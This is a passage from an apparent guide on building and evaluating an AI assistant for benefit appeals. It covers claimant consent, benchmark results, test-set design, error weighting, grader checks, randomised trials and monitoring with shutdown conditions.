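Collective action can also recover money that individuals would probably have given up on. In 2017 the DWP announced that it would correct a large underpayment of sickness benefits, but said the law barred it from paying arrears from before 21 October 2014. After a judicial review, it accepted that it must pay up to £150 million more, in up to 70,000 cases (Garden Court North Chambers, *Following judicial review, the DWP accepts it must pay*, 2018).

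But a win doesn't automatically help everyone with the same problem. Two disabled claimants won a case against the DWP over income they lost when they moved to Universal Credit, and their solicitors then won compensation for another 275 people. Leigh Day's *Thousands entitled to compensation after DWP settles lost income claim* (2025) says thousands of others had lost money in the same way but hadn't been able to bring a claim. An assistant with a list of matching cases could tell them about the win, if they had agreed to be contacted.

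### Consent and privacy

The assistant should ask for that agreement separately from its offer of help, and should help just as much if the claimant refuses. She may be happy for the service to count her case but not for a stranger to read it, so it needs at least three questions:

- "May we count your case, without your name, when we look for patterns?"
- "May an expert outside your case read your documents?"
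- "May we contact you if a lawyer or journalist is looking into the same problem?"

She should be able to change her answers later, though the service can't withdraw a figure it has already published. It should ask her again before giving her story to anyone, because her consent to a telephone call doesn't cover appearing in a newspaper. If she is under investigation for fraud, her documents should go only to her lawyer.

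A case record can identify someone even after her name is removed. If it describes a widowed foster carer in a small town who lost her benefit in March, her neighbours may recognise her, and the agency certainly will. The operator can publish broader categories, such as a region instead of a town, and withhold figures for very small groups. CPAG accepts anonymous case studies, which may encourage advisers to send more, but nobody can ask an anonymous claimant for a missing document or invite her to join a test case. An assistant can keep names and contact details in a separate, locked file and let staff match them to a case only if the claimant has agreed.

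## Testing the quality of advocacy before release

An operator can learn a lot about an appeals assistant before claimants rely on it by running it on old cases and comparing its work with what experienced advisers would have done. Some agencies and charities already test AI models on benefits questions, but according to All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, they have no common format, standard scoring criteria or public store of results. Parts of the existing public tests are useful, but none of the tests covers a whole benefit appeal.

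### Six separate scores

A single quality score can hide a disastrous weakness. An assistant that scored 95% on five parts of its work but zero on the sixth, because it missed every deadline, would still average 79%. The operator should therefore score each of the six parts separately.

| Score | What the marker checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct law and facts | Each rule was in force, and each fact comes from the claimant or a document | The letter says she had no earnings in a month when she had one small payment |
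| Strongest ground found | The argument most likely to change the result is there and comes first | The letter complains about delay and never mentions income averaging |
| Urgent steps taken | The assistant deals with deadlines, income and safety before drafting | She gets a good letter but loses the right to keep her benefit during the appeal |
| Honest account of the odds | The assistant gives her real chances and what they depend on | It calls her case strong when she has no proof of the decisive date |
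| Usable text | She can understand it, approve it and send it | She receives eight pages with gaps for her to fill in |
| Claimant's wishes followed | The assistant pursues the result she asked for | She wanted smaller deductions and got a full appeal |

Making the strongest case can conflict with following the claimant's wishes. For example, the strongest ground for appeal may need a letter from a doctor the claimant doesn't want to contact. A good assistant explains what she would lose by leaving the letter out, then drafts the appeal without it, and the marker should give full credit for that.

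The assistant's estimate of a claimant's chances is the hardest part to grade, because a claimant with a 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten. One solution is to have three advisers estimate the chances from the file, without knowing the result, and compare the assistant's estimate with theirs. The operator should count overstatements and understatements separately, because an assistant that overstates the chances by 20 points in half its cases and understates them by 20 points in the rest has an average error of zero despite misleading every claimant.

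### Public Benefits Bench

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which covers SNAP, is the closest thing to a public test of this work. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built it with two American nonprofits, the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America. It has 459 scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP policy experts checked the scoring criteria for each scenario. A model's score is the share of criteria it meets, out of 2,931 for the full set. Published scores come from a random sample of 230 scenarios.

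In each test, the model under test answers the question, GPT-5.5 simulates the person asking it, and Claude Opus 4.7 grades the result. For version 1.1, Vals AI ran 12 models under four conditions, with and without web search and with and without a conversation after the first reply.

| Average score of 12 models | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

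Conversation alone added 24.5 percentage points and web search alone added 4.5. Vals AI draws a comparison with benefits offices, where a well-conducted interview is known to be the best way to prevent errors. More searching didn't reliably improve scores. Kimi K2.6 made about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 19 and scored 68.1%.

The gain from conversation may be smaller with real claimants. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, a simulated person asks how long unused benefits stay on her card. Her instructions included points that a good answer should cover, such as the notice a state must give before removing the money. She asked about the notice herself, and none of the model's replies contained a question. A frightened claimant with a debt letter is unlikely to raise such points unprompted, so an operator's own test needs a simulated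 claimant who doesn't know what to ask.

Claude Opus 5 led the table on 12 October 2026 and was still first on a Vals AI page from November. Some of the October results are below.

| Model | Score | Cost per test | Model's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | $3.95 | 30 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% | $7.48 | 48 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6% | $5.95 | 80 minutes |
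| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.8% | $2.79 | 26 minutes |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 68.9% | $0.08 | 37 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | $8.85 | 61 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.6% | $2.49 | 31 minutes |

MiMo V2.6 Pro came within eight points of the leader at about a fiftieth of the cost, which may interest a charity. More importantly, newer models sometimes did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored six points below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who upgrades because the new model is better at mathematics or programming could unknowingly make the benefits advice worse, so every change of model needs a fresh test. Comparisons with older figures also need a fresh test, because Vals AI has archived a first version of the benchmark whose scores can't be compared with these.

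Even the best score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle an appeal. Only 14 of the 230 scored questions concern denials or terminations and 6 concern overpayments or fraud, together less than 9% of the total. The 12 models averaged 57.3% on the first group and 41.5% on the second, but six questions are far too few to support a ranking. The models also did not have to read a decision letter, search a case file or write an appeal.

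Each criterion also counts equally. In the sample, a model would lose as much credit for omitting a warning about card theft as for giving the wrong expiry date. Vals AI wants to sort questions by their stakes in future versions, since failing to find an office's opening hours is much less serious than misleading somebody about their eligibility.

Models struggled on the benchmark when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, a recent change in the law, or several rules at once. A benefit appeal can easily involve all three.

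### What other tests add

Propel, whose app millions of SNAP recipients use, wrote its tests from the recipient's side. *Building a SNAP LLM eval* starts by observing that a state agency and a legal aid lawyer might properly answer the same question differently, since the lawyer serves one client. One specific harm it looks for is telling an eligible person that she is ineligible. Propel tests four abilities: knowing the rules, noticing when the answer depends on the state or household, helping with practical problems, and writing plainly. In one pair of questions, somebody with no income and $10,000 in the bank asks whether she can get SNAP. The right answer is no in Texas and yes in California.

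Propel published 25 sample cases. They take little effort to run because most need only a yes, a no or a letter from a multiple-choice list. Older models scored between 48% and 80% on them, but those scores don't show how current models would do. In the case closest to an appeal, a person writes that she has received a letter saying she owes about $3,000 in overpayments and asks what to do. The sample answer key requires only that the reply be readable at sixth-grade level, roughly that of an 11-year-old, so a reply that told her in short, simple words to pay at once would pass. Other test writers should avoid this weakness.

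In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino, who also designed these tests, put the $10,000 question to 44 old and new models in August and September 2025, without naming a state. Early models such as GPT-3.5 suggested that the savings might rule the person out, although most applicants in 37 states face no limit on savings. GPT-5 explained that the answer depended on the state and that most states didn't count savings. Guarino advises keeping a hard question and asking it again whenever a new model appears. The falls in scores on Public Benefits Bench, where he had expected improvement, are a second reason to do so.

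*Measuring What Matters*, a Stanford study by Hagan of what people want from legal answers, drew on interviews with 46 members of the public who tried AI tools and on rankings by 21 legal professionals. Hagan concluded that a good answer should be accurate, give clear steps to take, help people feel able to act, and urge caution without frightening them off. Neither group gave legal citations a high priority. The most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as a wrong deadline or the wrong court. Partly true answers were more dangerous than plainly wrong ones because people believed them.

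Hagan argues that a slightly less precise answer with clear steps can be more useful than an accurate one without them, and gives the example of telling a tenant that she often has seven days to respond. That is sensible for a website that has no details of the tenant's case. An appeals assistant has the decision letter and a program to calculate the date, so whoever marks its answers should accept only the exact deadline.

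A longer checklist, Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, adds criteria that an appeals test should borrow, such as whether the answer asks for missing facts, describes forms correctly, and gives everyone the same level of detail. It also includes a disclaimer telling the person to speak to a lawyer. Hagan found that too many such warnings stop people from acting, so a marker should give credit for a warning only if it names a real risk in the person's case or a service that will take the case.

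These lists judge answers to questions. DLawBench, a benchmark of simulated legal consultations by Zhang and colleagues, is more useful for testing whether the assistant found the best argument. In one of its cases, a factory worker signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day he left hospital, before anybody had assessed his disability. He believed the agreement was invalid because the factory had pressured him. The appeal court revoked it on a different ground, that it was grossly unfair. One small model adopted the worker's argument, misstated the 4,000 yuan as 40,000, and scored zero on the legal issues.

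Zhang and colleagues could detect this by comparing the client's version of the case with the court's. They also scored whether each model asked the questions experts thought necessary. GPT-5.5 asked 58% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 asked 36%. An appeals test should use both methods and add documents.

### Checklists or comparisons

A marker can score a draft against a rubric or choose the better of two drafts. *JudgmentBench* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, compares these methods on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task, each at a different intended level of quality. Practising lawyers then either scored the three answers with an expert-written rubric or picked the better answer in each pair.

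The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Comparison scored 0.908 and the rubrics scored 0.150. Comparison was also quicker, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgment against 4.74 for the rubrics. The lawyers' rubric scores varied widely, so the rubrics' low correlation was not due to nearly every answer meeting the rubric.

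This is a poor result for rubrics, though the standard was artificial. The intended quality levels came from instructions to be more or less thorough, precise and nuanced. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 check them, it preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one only 69% of the time. General polish may also matter more in commercial memos than in a benefit appeal.

Paired comparisons alone can't show whether an assistant is good enough to release, because one draft wins even if both miss the deadline. An operator can use them to choose between two versions of the letter-writing instructions, but should use a rubric to check whether a draft omits the payslip or misstates the rule. *JudgmentBench* recommends keeping rubrics for this kind of diagnosis.

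### A test set of 200 closed cases

Since no public test covers appeals properly, the operator needs its own. Closed cases are best because the file is complete and advisers can see how the agency responded. A set of 200 cases could be composed as follows.

| Type of case | Number | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|---|
| A ground that can win | 80 | Find it, prove it and put it first |
| An urgent step | 40 | Take the step before drafting anything else |
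| An appeal she shouldn't bring | 40 | Explain why, and offer something more useful |
| A fraud interview | 20 | Stop asking for her account and bring in a lawyer |
| Adverse case law | 20 | Warn her, and preserve the argument if there is a specific reason to |

The 80 winnable cases could include ten for each of the seven kinds of error in the search order, from a wrong record to an unfair procedure, and ten with several errors. In about half of the 80, the claimant should start with a mistaken theory of her own, as the factory worker did.

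The urgent test cases should cover imminent deadlines, payments that will stop unless the claimant acts, threatened evictions and danger to her. The assistant should have to infer the urgency from a date on the letter or a passing remark, such as a mention that her partner reads her messages.

The 40 cases that shouldn't go to appeal prevent an assistant from passing by encouraging everyone to appeal. In some of these cases, the decision will be correct. In others, filing a late form or requesting a waiver would help the claimant sooner, or an appeal would endanger an award she already has. The simulated claimant should want to appeal in every case and sometimes insist after hearing the advice, so that the marker can check whether the assistant still gives her the appeal deadline.

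An assistant could likewise pass every fraud case by sending everyone to a lawyer. A few of the other 180 cases should therefore contain harmless details, such as a job interview or a routine review, that resemble a fraud investigation. Several of the fraud letters should not contain the word "fraud". Of the 20 cases with adverse law, half might include something specific that supports the argument, such as a dissenting judge, and the other half might include nothing that does.

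Legal aid organisations could supply case files for testing, with their clients' permission. Unpublished cases are safer than reported judgments, which may have been in the model's training data and could be reproduced from it. The operator should remove names but keep the real dates, and tell the assistant what day to treat as today. Moving a case forward by a year could change which law and deadline apply.

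Two advisers should independently write an answer key for each case before they see its outcome. The outcome can help check their answers but shouldn't replace them. *JudgmentBench* notes that a strong court brief can lose on bad facts, and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side. If the advisers still disagree after discussing the case with a third, the case doesn't belong in the test set.

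A model can play the claimant, using only her account and the papers she has at home. It must not see the answer key. Running each case with DLawBench's four kinds of client gives 800 conversations and would show whether the assistant fails the people who say least. To tell whether a score of, say, 80% is good, the operator should also put the same cases through an ordinary chatbot and give a sample to advisers working unaided.

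Testing on the smaller groups can reveal a common fault but can't rule out a rare one. If an assistant handles all *n* cases correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* (the exact 95% upper confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)).

| Cases passed without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 80 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |

An assistant could handle all 20 test fraud interviews correctly and still fail one claimant in seven in real use. Running each case in four styles helps less than it seems, because an assistant that misreads a letter in one style will probably misread it in all four. For the most dangerous situations, advisers should invent more cases until they have a few hundred.

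The developers must not use the test cases to improve the assistant. Vals AI keeps its test sets private so that nobody can train a model on them, and a charity has the same problem on a smaller scale. Each time its developers study a failure and adjust the assistant's instructions, they learn a little about what is in the test. They need a separate set of practice cases, and the operator should replace some of the private test cases after each release.

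### Weighting the errors

An error count gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a missed deadline. A simple remedy is to weight each error by how much it would harm the claimant.

- A minor error has a weight of 1. She can still use the letter, although it repeats a fact or includes an unnecessary paragraph.
- A recoverable loss has a weight of 5. The assistant leaves out a payslip, for example, and she gets her money two months later after sending it.
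- An irreversible loss has a weight of 25. She loses her right to appeal, gives investigators an admission, or loses an award she would have kept.

Suppose two assistants work through the same cases.

| | Minor | Recoverable | Irreversible | Errors | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 × 1 + 4 × 25 = 106 |
| Assistant B | 14 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 14 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 19 |

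Assistant A makes a third fewer errors than the other assistant but is much worse overall. The exact weights are a matter of judgment, but the ranking doesn't depend on them much. With the other weights unchanged, A remains worse as long as an irreversible loss counts for more than 3.25 minor errors, and an adviser is very unlikely to weight it lower than that.

Weights alone are not enough, because on this scale 25 clumsy sentences are as bad as one lost right of appeal, which no claimant would accept. The operator should add a fixed rule that any irreversible error blocks the release until somebody has found the cause, corrected it and tested the correction on new cases. If one mistake leads to several others, the marker should count only the worst, or a single misread date could cause an otherwise sound assistant to fail.

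The test set also has a higher share of dangerous cases than ordinary use would. Fraud interviews make up 10% of it but might make up 2% of real requests. If an assistant averages 2.5 points of weighted error on those cases and 0.5 on all the others, its overall average is 0.70 on the test but would be 0.54 in use. The operator should publish the average error for each type of case, so that a service with a different mix of claimants can calculate its own overall average.

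### Checking an AI grader

Marking 800 conversations by hand takes a long time, so most developers use a language model to grade them. Code alone can compare a deadline with the correct date, redo a calculation, confirm that a citation comes from the approved library, and check that the assistant sent a fraud case to a lawyer. An AI grader can then answer narrow questions about the text, such as "Does the letter say that an annual total doesn't show fortnightly earnings?" Advisers should still judge whether the assistant found the strongest ground, unless the answer key names that ground exactly.

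AI graders vary widely in how closely they agree with experts. Vals AI's grader agreed with SNAP specialists on 80.6% of 124 criteria. It failed 15 answers that the specialists had passed and passed 7 that they had failed. Zhang and colleagues reached 95.5% agreement on 422 items by taking the median score of three graders from different companies. When the model under test came from the same company as one of the graders, they excluded that grader and averaged the other two scores. In *JudgmentBench*, where the graders had to judge overall quality, GPT-5.4's judgments correlated only weakly with the lawyers' rankings, at 0.200 for rubrics and 0.375 for comparisons. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did better, at 0.611 for comparisons, so a more powerful model isn't necessarily a better grader.

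A grader's mistakes can distort a published score considerably. If a grader passes a share *h* of the criteria that are met and a share *f* of those that are not, and reports a score of *o*, the true score is (*o* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*). In Vals AI's comparison, *h* was 67 out of 82, or 81.7%, and *f* was 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. At those rates, Claude Opus 5's 76.9% would correspond to a true score of about 93%. That estimate is too uncertain to quote as a result, because the error rates come from only 20 answers, all by a different model. If *h* were 90%, the true score would be 82%. Still, the calculation shows that a strict grader could make a good assistant look mediocre, and a lenient one could do the reverse.

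Overall agreement with advisers is a poor measure of whether a grader catches the worst errors. If 4 conversations in 200 contain an irreversible error, a grader that passes everything agrees with the advisers 98% of the time and misses all four. The operator should separately report the share of irreversible errors the grader caught. Since real ones will be rare, advisers can plant some in good conversations by moving a deadline by a day, deleting the warning about an existing award, or adding a sentence that admits knowing about an overpayment.

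Advisers should mark cases without seeing the grader's verdict. Two advisers should mark some of the same cases to measure how often they agree, because the grader can't be expected to agree with advisers more often than they agree with each other. Advisers should also have the answer key and the sources, since the Los Angeles caseworkers often accepted plausible wrong answers when they had nothing to check them against.

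A charity may not need an AI grader for the final decision on a release. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took 4.74 minutes to apply a rubric, and at that rate one adviser could mark 200 cases in about 16 hours. Reading each whole conversation and its documents might take three times as long, which is still little more than a week's work. The AI grader is more useful between releases, when developers change the instructions several times a day and want to know quickly whether something has broken. The grader needs retesting against the advisers whenever its own model changes, because a new model could raise the assistant's score even if the advice stayed the same.

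## Measuring whether claimants end up better off

Tests on closed cases can show that an assistant drafts well, but not whether the people who use it get their money. An operator can raise the most obvious figure to publish, the share of appeals the assistant wins, by turning away difficult cases, without helping anybody.

### Why the win rate misleads

Suppose 100 people have arguable cases. A selective service takes the 40 strongest and wins 34 of them (85%). A broader service takes 80 and wins 56 (70%). The broader service has a lower win rate, but 22 more people get the right result. If both services won the same 34 strong cases, the other 22 wins came from the 40 harder cases that the selective service would not have taken.

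The broader service loses 24 cases and the selective one loses 6, and every losing claimant has spent months waiting for nothing. Before deciding which service is better, a funder needs to know how much losing harmed those people, which the win rate doesn't measure.

Comparing people who had help with people who didn't can be just as misleading. Hansard (1987), the official record of the British Parliament, gives the results of 125,838 benefit appeals heard in 1986.

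| Who came to the hearing | Hearings | Claimant won |
|---|---|---|
| A representative | 27,282 | 47.8% |
| The claimant, without a representative | 41,539 | 32.0% |
| Nobody for the claimant | 57,017 | 9.4% |

Claimants without a representative won 18.9% of their appeals, 29 percentage points less than those with one. More than half of the unrepresented appeals had nobody there to argue them, and among claimants who attended, the gap was 16 points. Some of that gap probably reflects who gets help, since advisers choose promising cases and well-organised people are better at finding advisers. Later figures have the same weakness. JUSTICE reports a 47% success rate for all British benefit appeals in 2012/13 and 63% for those with representation. *Supporting justice*, a Citizens Advice study of appeals over support for asylum seekers, found a success rate of 39% without a lawyer and between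 61% and 71% with one.

### What to count instead

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | People who got the right result, divided by everyone who sought help | Whether the service avoids hard cases |
| Money restored | Payments and cancelled debts after a year, minus anything claimants lost | Whether wins are worth having |
| Time to payment | Share of people paid within 30, 90 and 180 days of first contact | Whether help comes too late |
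| Harm | Missed deadlines, reduced awards and damaging admissions per 1,000 people | Disasters that an average hides |
| Stress | The same short questionnaire at first contact and three months later | Whether the process wears people out |
| Gaps between groups | All of the above by language, disability and digital skill | Who the service fails |

A claimant can get the right result without winning, for example by dropping a hopeless appeal on good advice and getting smaller deductions. Two advisers can judge whether each claimant in a random sample got the right result, using the full case file and without knowing whether the assistant was involved. The sample must include people who gave up halfway, because the assistant may have caused them to.

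The operator should publish the median amount recovered as well as the average. If nine people recover £300 each and one recovers £20,000, the average is £2,270, which is not close to what any of them received. The operator should also send the stress questionnaire to people who lost or dropped out. JUSTICE notes that appeals are particularly stressful for vulnerable claimants, and a survey of only winners would miss many of them.

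The win rate can even make the group that fares worse look better served. Suppose 100 English speakers and 100 people who need another language contact the service. Of the English speakers, 80 appeal and 48 win, a rate of 60%. Of the others, 40 appeal and 26 win, a rate of 65%. But 48% of all the English speakers who asked for help won, compared with 26% of the others.

### What human help achieves

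Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn's *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (1989) tried to separate the effect of representation from the strength of the case. According to Mullen's *Representation at Tribunals* (1990), the study covered social security, employment, immigration and mental health tribunals in Britain, using case files, interviews and observation. It used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the other recorded factors constant. Specialist representation raised the chance of success, from 20% to 35% at mental health tribunals (Hansard, 1993). Williams's *Litigants in person* (2011), a research review for the Ministry of Justice, adds that in some types of case specialists without legal qualifications did as well as lawyers.

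Mullen called the general conclusion "virtually unassailable", which goes too far because regression can adjust only for what the researchers recorded. For example, an adviser might decline a case because the claimant contradicted herself on the telephone, and the contradiction may not appear in any file.

In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak avoided this problem by randomly choosing which claimants would be offered representation. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by supervised law students, received more requests for help with unemployment benefit appeals than it could accept. From 2008 to 2010, students interviewed each caller before the researchers made the random choice. Of the 207 claimants, 78 received an offer and 129 received the telephone numbers of other services.

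| | Offer of help | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant won | 76% | 72% |
| Average time from interview to decision | 53.1 days | 37.3 days |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in wins runs from −6 to +16 percentage points, so the offer may have done nothing or helped a fair amount. A trial would need about 277 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 72% to 82%. The delay is very unlikely to be due to chance. It mattered most to the roughly one-third of clients whom the state had wrongly refused and who would eventually win, because they received no benefits while they waited.

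The trial measured the effect of offering representation rather than the effect of having it. Greiner and Pattanayak report that between 39% and 49% of people without an offer found a representative elsewhere, while fewer than 10% of those with an offer went without one. The offer therefore changed whether someone had a representative in only about half the cases. If other representatives were as good as Harvard's, having one would have about twice the effect of the offer, or nine points instead of just under five. The uncertainty range would also double, to between about −12 and +32 points. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about the effect of representation itself.

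Some readers were less cautious. The blog post *iatrogenic legal assistance* (2011), whose title borrows the medical term for harm caused by treatment, concluded that the offers had hurt claimants. Selbin, Charn and colleagues (2012), in *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice*, also thought the offer might have harmed clients' interests, and treated the study as a reason for more research. The delay is evidence of harm, but the study can't show that claimants were worse off overall. It used official records, which don't include stress or the date a payment arrived, and it couldn't rule out a worthwhile rise in wins.

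Greiner and Pattanayak suggest three reasons why good lawyering might have made little difference. The people who found the bureau may have been unusually capable, the judges may already have helped claimants without lawyers, or the issues may have been simple. All three could also apply to an appeals assistant. If its operator advertises it only online, for example, it will attract many people who would have managed without it.

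Results vary between courts. Williams describes a randomised experiment in New York's housing court in which free lawyers greatly improved the results for poor tenants. Cases took longer to reach judgment, but the parties filed fewer motions afterwards. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared an offer of full representation with referral to a lawyer for the day in a Massachusetts housing court and found no statistically significant difference. *The Impact of Counsel* (Sandefur, 2010) finds that the advantage of having a lawyer varies widely and seems to depend partly on how complicated the procedure is.

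The nearest human equivalent to an appeals assistant is an adviser who prepares a claimant to speak for herself. Williams found only one study of this kind of help, by Michael Adler. Adler found that in some types of tribunal case, people who had advice beforehand did almost as well as people with a representative. This is encouraging, though the advised claimants may have differed from the others. Shanahan, Carpenter and Mark warn that limited help rarely includes a challenge to the law itself. An operator can watch for this by counting how often the assistant preserves an argument or refers a case to lawyers.

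### Complaints that look AI-written

Evidence about AI help is weaker because nobody assigned it at random in the best data available. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts. Software scored each complaint for signs of AI writing (even sentence lengths, words typical of AI and varied vocabulary) and flagged those that passed a threshold based on filings from before ChatGPT. The main comparison covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release and written without a court form.

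| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional and ended in dismissal more often. The difference in win rates means little because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. Three of those were wins (6.4%), and one more would have raised the rate to 8.5%.

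The dismissal rate could be higher even if AI damaged no one's case, because AI may encourage people with weaker claims to sue. Suppose AI has no effect on the complaints themselves, and courts dismiss 54% of those from people who would have sued anyway and 70% of those from people with weaker claims who sue because of AI. If each group files half the complaints, courts will dismiss 62% overall. Cohen-Sasson raises this possibility, but also suggests that AI may produce impressive prose without the specific facts judges look for. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

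It also can't show who used AI, because some people write evenly without AI, and others use it for research or translation, which leaves no trace in the style. The outcome figures cover only closed cases, and cases that courts dismiss early close sooner. Finally, the rates don't show the gain from people suing who otherwise never would have. If twice as many people file and the same share win, the number of winners doubles but the rate stays the same.

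AI may not reach the poorest claimants by itself. As more people sued without lawyers, the share who had a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

### A fair trial of an appeals assistant

An operator can find out whether its assistant helps by copying the Harvard design. Randomising is easiest to justify when there isn't enough help for everyone, because some people will go without anyway. Software can serve any number of people, but a new service will probably have to limit its places at first because its advisers can supervise only so many cases.

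1. Screen people before randomising. Fraud allegations, imminent evictions and other emergencies go straight to an adviser and stay out of the trial. If the service rejects hopeless cases, it must do so at this point, or the two groups will differ.
2. Ask for consent, and record each person's language, disability and confidence with technology. At Harvard, only two or three eligible callers out of more than 200 refused.
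3. Randomise the offer of the assistant and tell the claimant within a day. If the chance of an offer changes during the trial, as it did at Harvard with the students' timetable, the analysis has to allow for that.
4. Give the control group the best ordinary help: the exact deadline, an approved template letter and the numbers of local advisers. The service shouldn't hide a deadline from anybody for the sake of research.
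5. Follow everyone for a year, and analyse people in the group to which chance assigned them. Removing people who ignored the offer would leave a more motivated group to compare with the controls.
6. Get decisions and payment dates from the agency, with the claimant's permission, so that the results include people who stop answering messages.

Many people in the control group will use a general chatbot. The operator should ask about this but not forbid it, because they would have access to a chatbot without the service. A charity unwilling to withhold the assistant can give it to everyone and randomise who gets something scarce, such as an adviser's check of the draft. That trial would show whether the check is worth its cost.

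The number of people needed depends on the size of the improvement. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two groups and *p̄* is their average, each group needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, known as its power.

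| Rise in correct outcomes | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 82 |
| 60% to 70% | 356 |
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 |

A trial needs roughly four times as many people to detect an improvement half as large. The average improvement shrinks when some people don't use the assistant they are offered, as Propel found with its chat assistant. If an appeals assistant adds ten percentage points for those who use it and only half do, the average gain is five points, and the trial needs about 1,470 people in each group instead of 356. Comparing the benefit between two equal halves of the claimants, such as those who are confident online and those who aren't, also takes about four times as many people as measuring the overall benefit. A single charity may therefore have to run a trial jointly with others.

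Advisers can make the assistant's effect look smaller if they learn something from it and use that to help people in the control group. Randomising whole offices prevents this, but claimants at one office tend to have similar results, so each adds less information. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claimants per office and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 20 claimants per office and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the number of claimants needed rises from 356 to nearly 700.

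The operator should also follow both groups over the same period. The Proof Over Precedent podcast *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* discusses a trial of free lawyers during which an emergency housing fund ran out. The trial ran both before and after that change, which helped the researchers learn when lawyers make a difference. An operator that only compared this year's claimants with last year's would confuse the effect of such a change with the effect of its assistant.

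### Monitoring the assistant in use

A trial's results can become outdated as rules change, suppliers replace models, and different people start using the service. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that American agencies have a legal duty to evaluate the AI they use in benefits, because lawsuits by a few claimants can't keep up with its speed and scale. They cite the US tax authority's evaluation of a telephone help line that combines staff with machine assistance. Their argument concerns agencies, but a charity whose assistant advises thousands of people has the same practical problem.

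Experts should review a random sample of cases every month, including abandoned ones. If 2% of cases contain a serious error, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Reviewers should also read extra cases from the riskiest categories, but exclude those from the estimated error rate. Six months later, staff should contact some of the claimants in the reviewed cases to find out whether they were paid.

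Claimants need to be able to complain by telephone, in their own language, to somebody who didn't build the assistant. Whoever takes the complaint should first check whether the claimant can still meet her deadline, then investigate the software. A low number of complaints doesn't prove that the service is safe, because a claimant who received bad advice may blame herself or the agency.

The operator should write an incident report within days of every serious error. The report should cover what the assistant did, what caused the error, who else received the same advice, and what staff have done for them. If a wrong rule affected 40 people, the operator has to find all 40 while they can still appeal. The operator should also send a version of the report without personal details to other organisations that use the same software.

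The operator should decide before release what would make it switch the assistant off. Suitable conditions might be:

| Event | What to switch off |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives a wrong deadline | Deadline advice for that benefit, until staff have checked every open case |
| The law changes before a specialist has approved the new rule | Drafting that relies on the old rule |
| A claimant in danger doesn't reach a person | All new conversations, until the handover works |
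| The supplier changes the model without warning | All new cases, until the new model passes the release tests |
| Two claimants suffer irreversible harm from the same unexplained cause | The whole service |

Switching off the assistant can also hurt people, particularly anyone with an appeal due that week, so the operator should disable only the smallest part that removes the danger. Claimants with open cases must still have access to their documents and deadlines, and an adviser should call those with the least time left. Staff should rehearse the shutdown before release. A named person should decide when to do it, and that person must be able to act on weekends and have a job that doesn't depend on how many people use the service.
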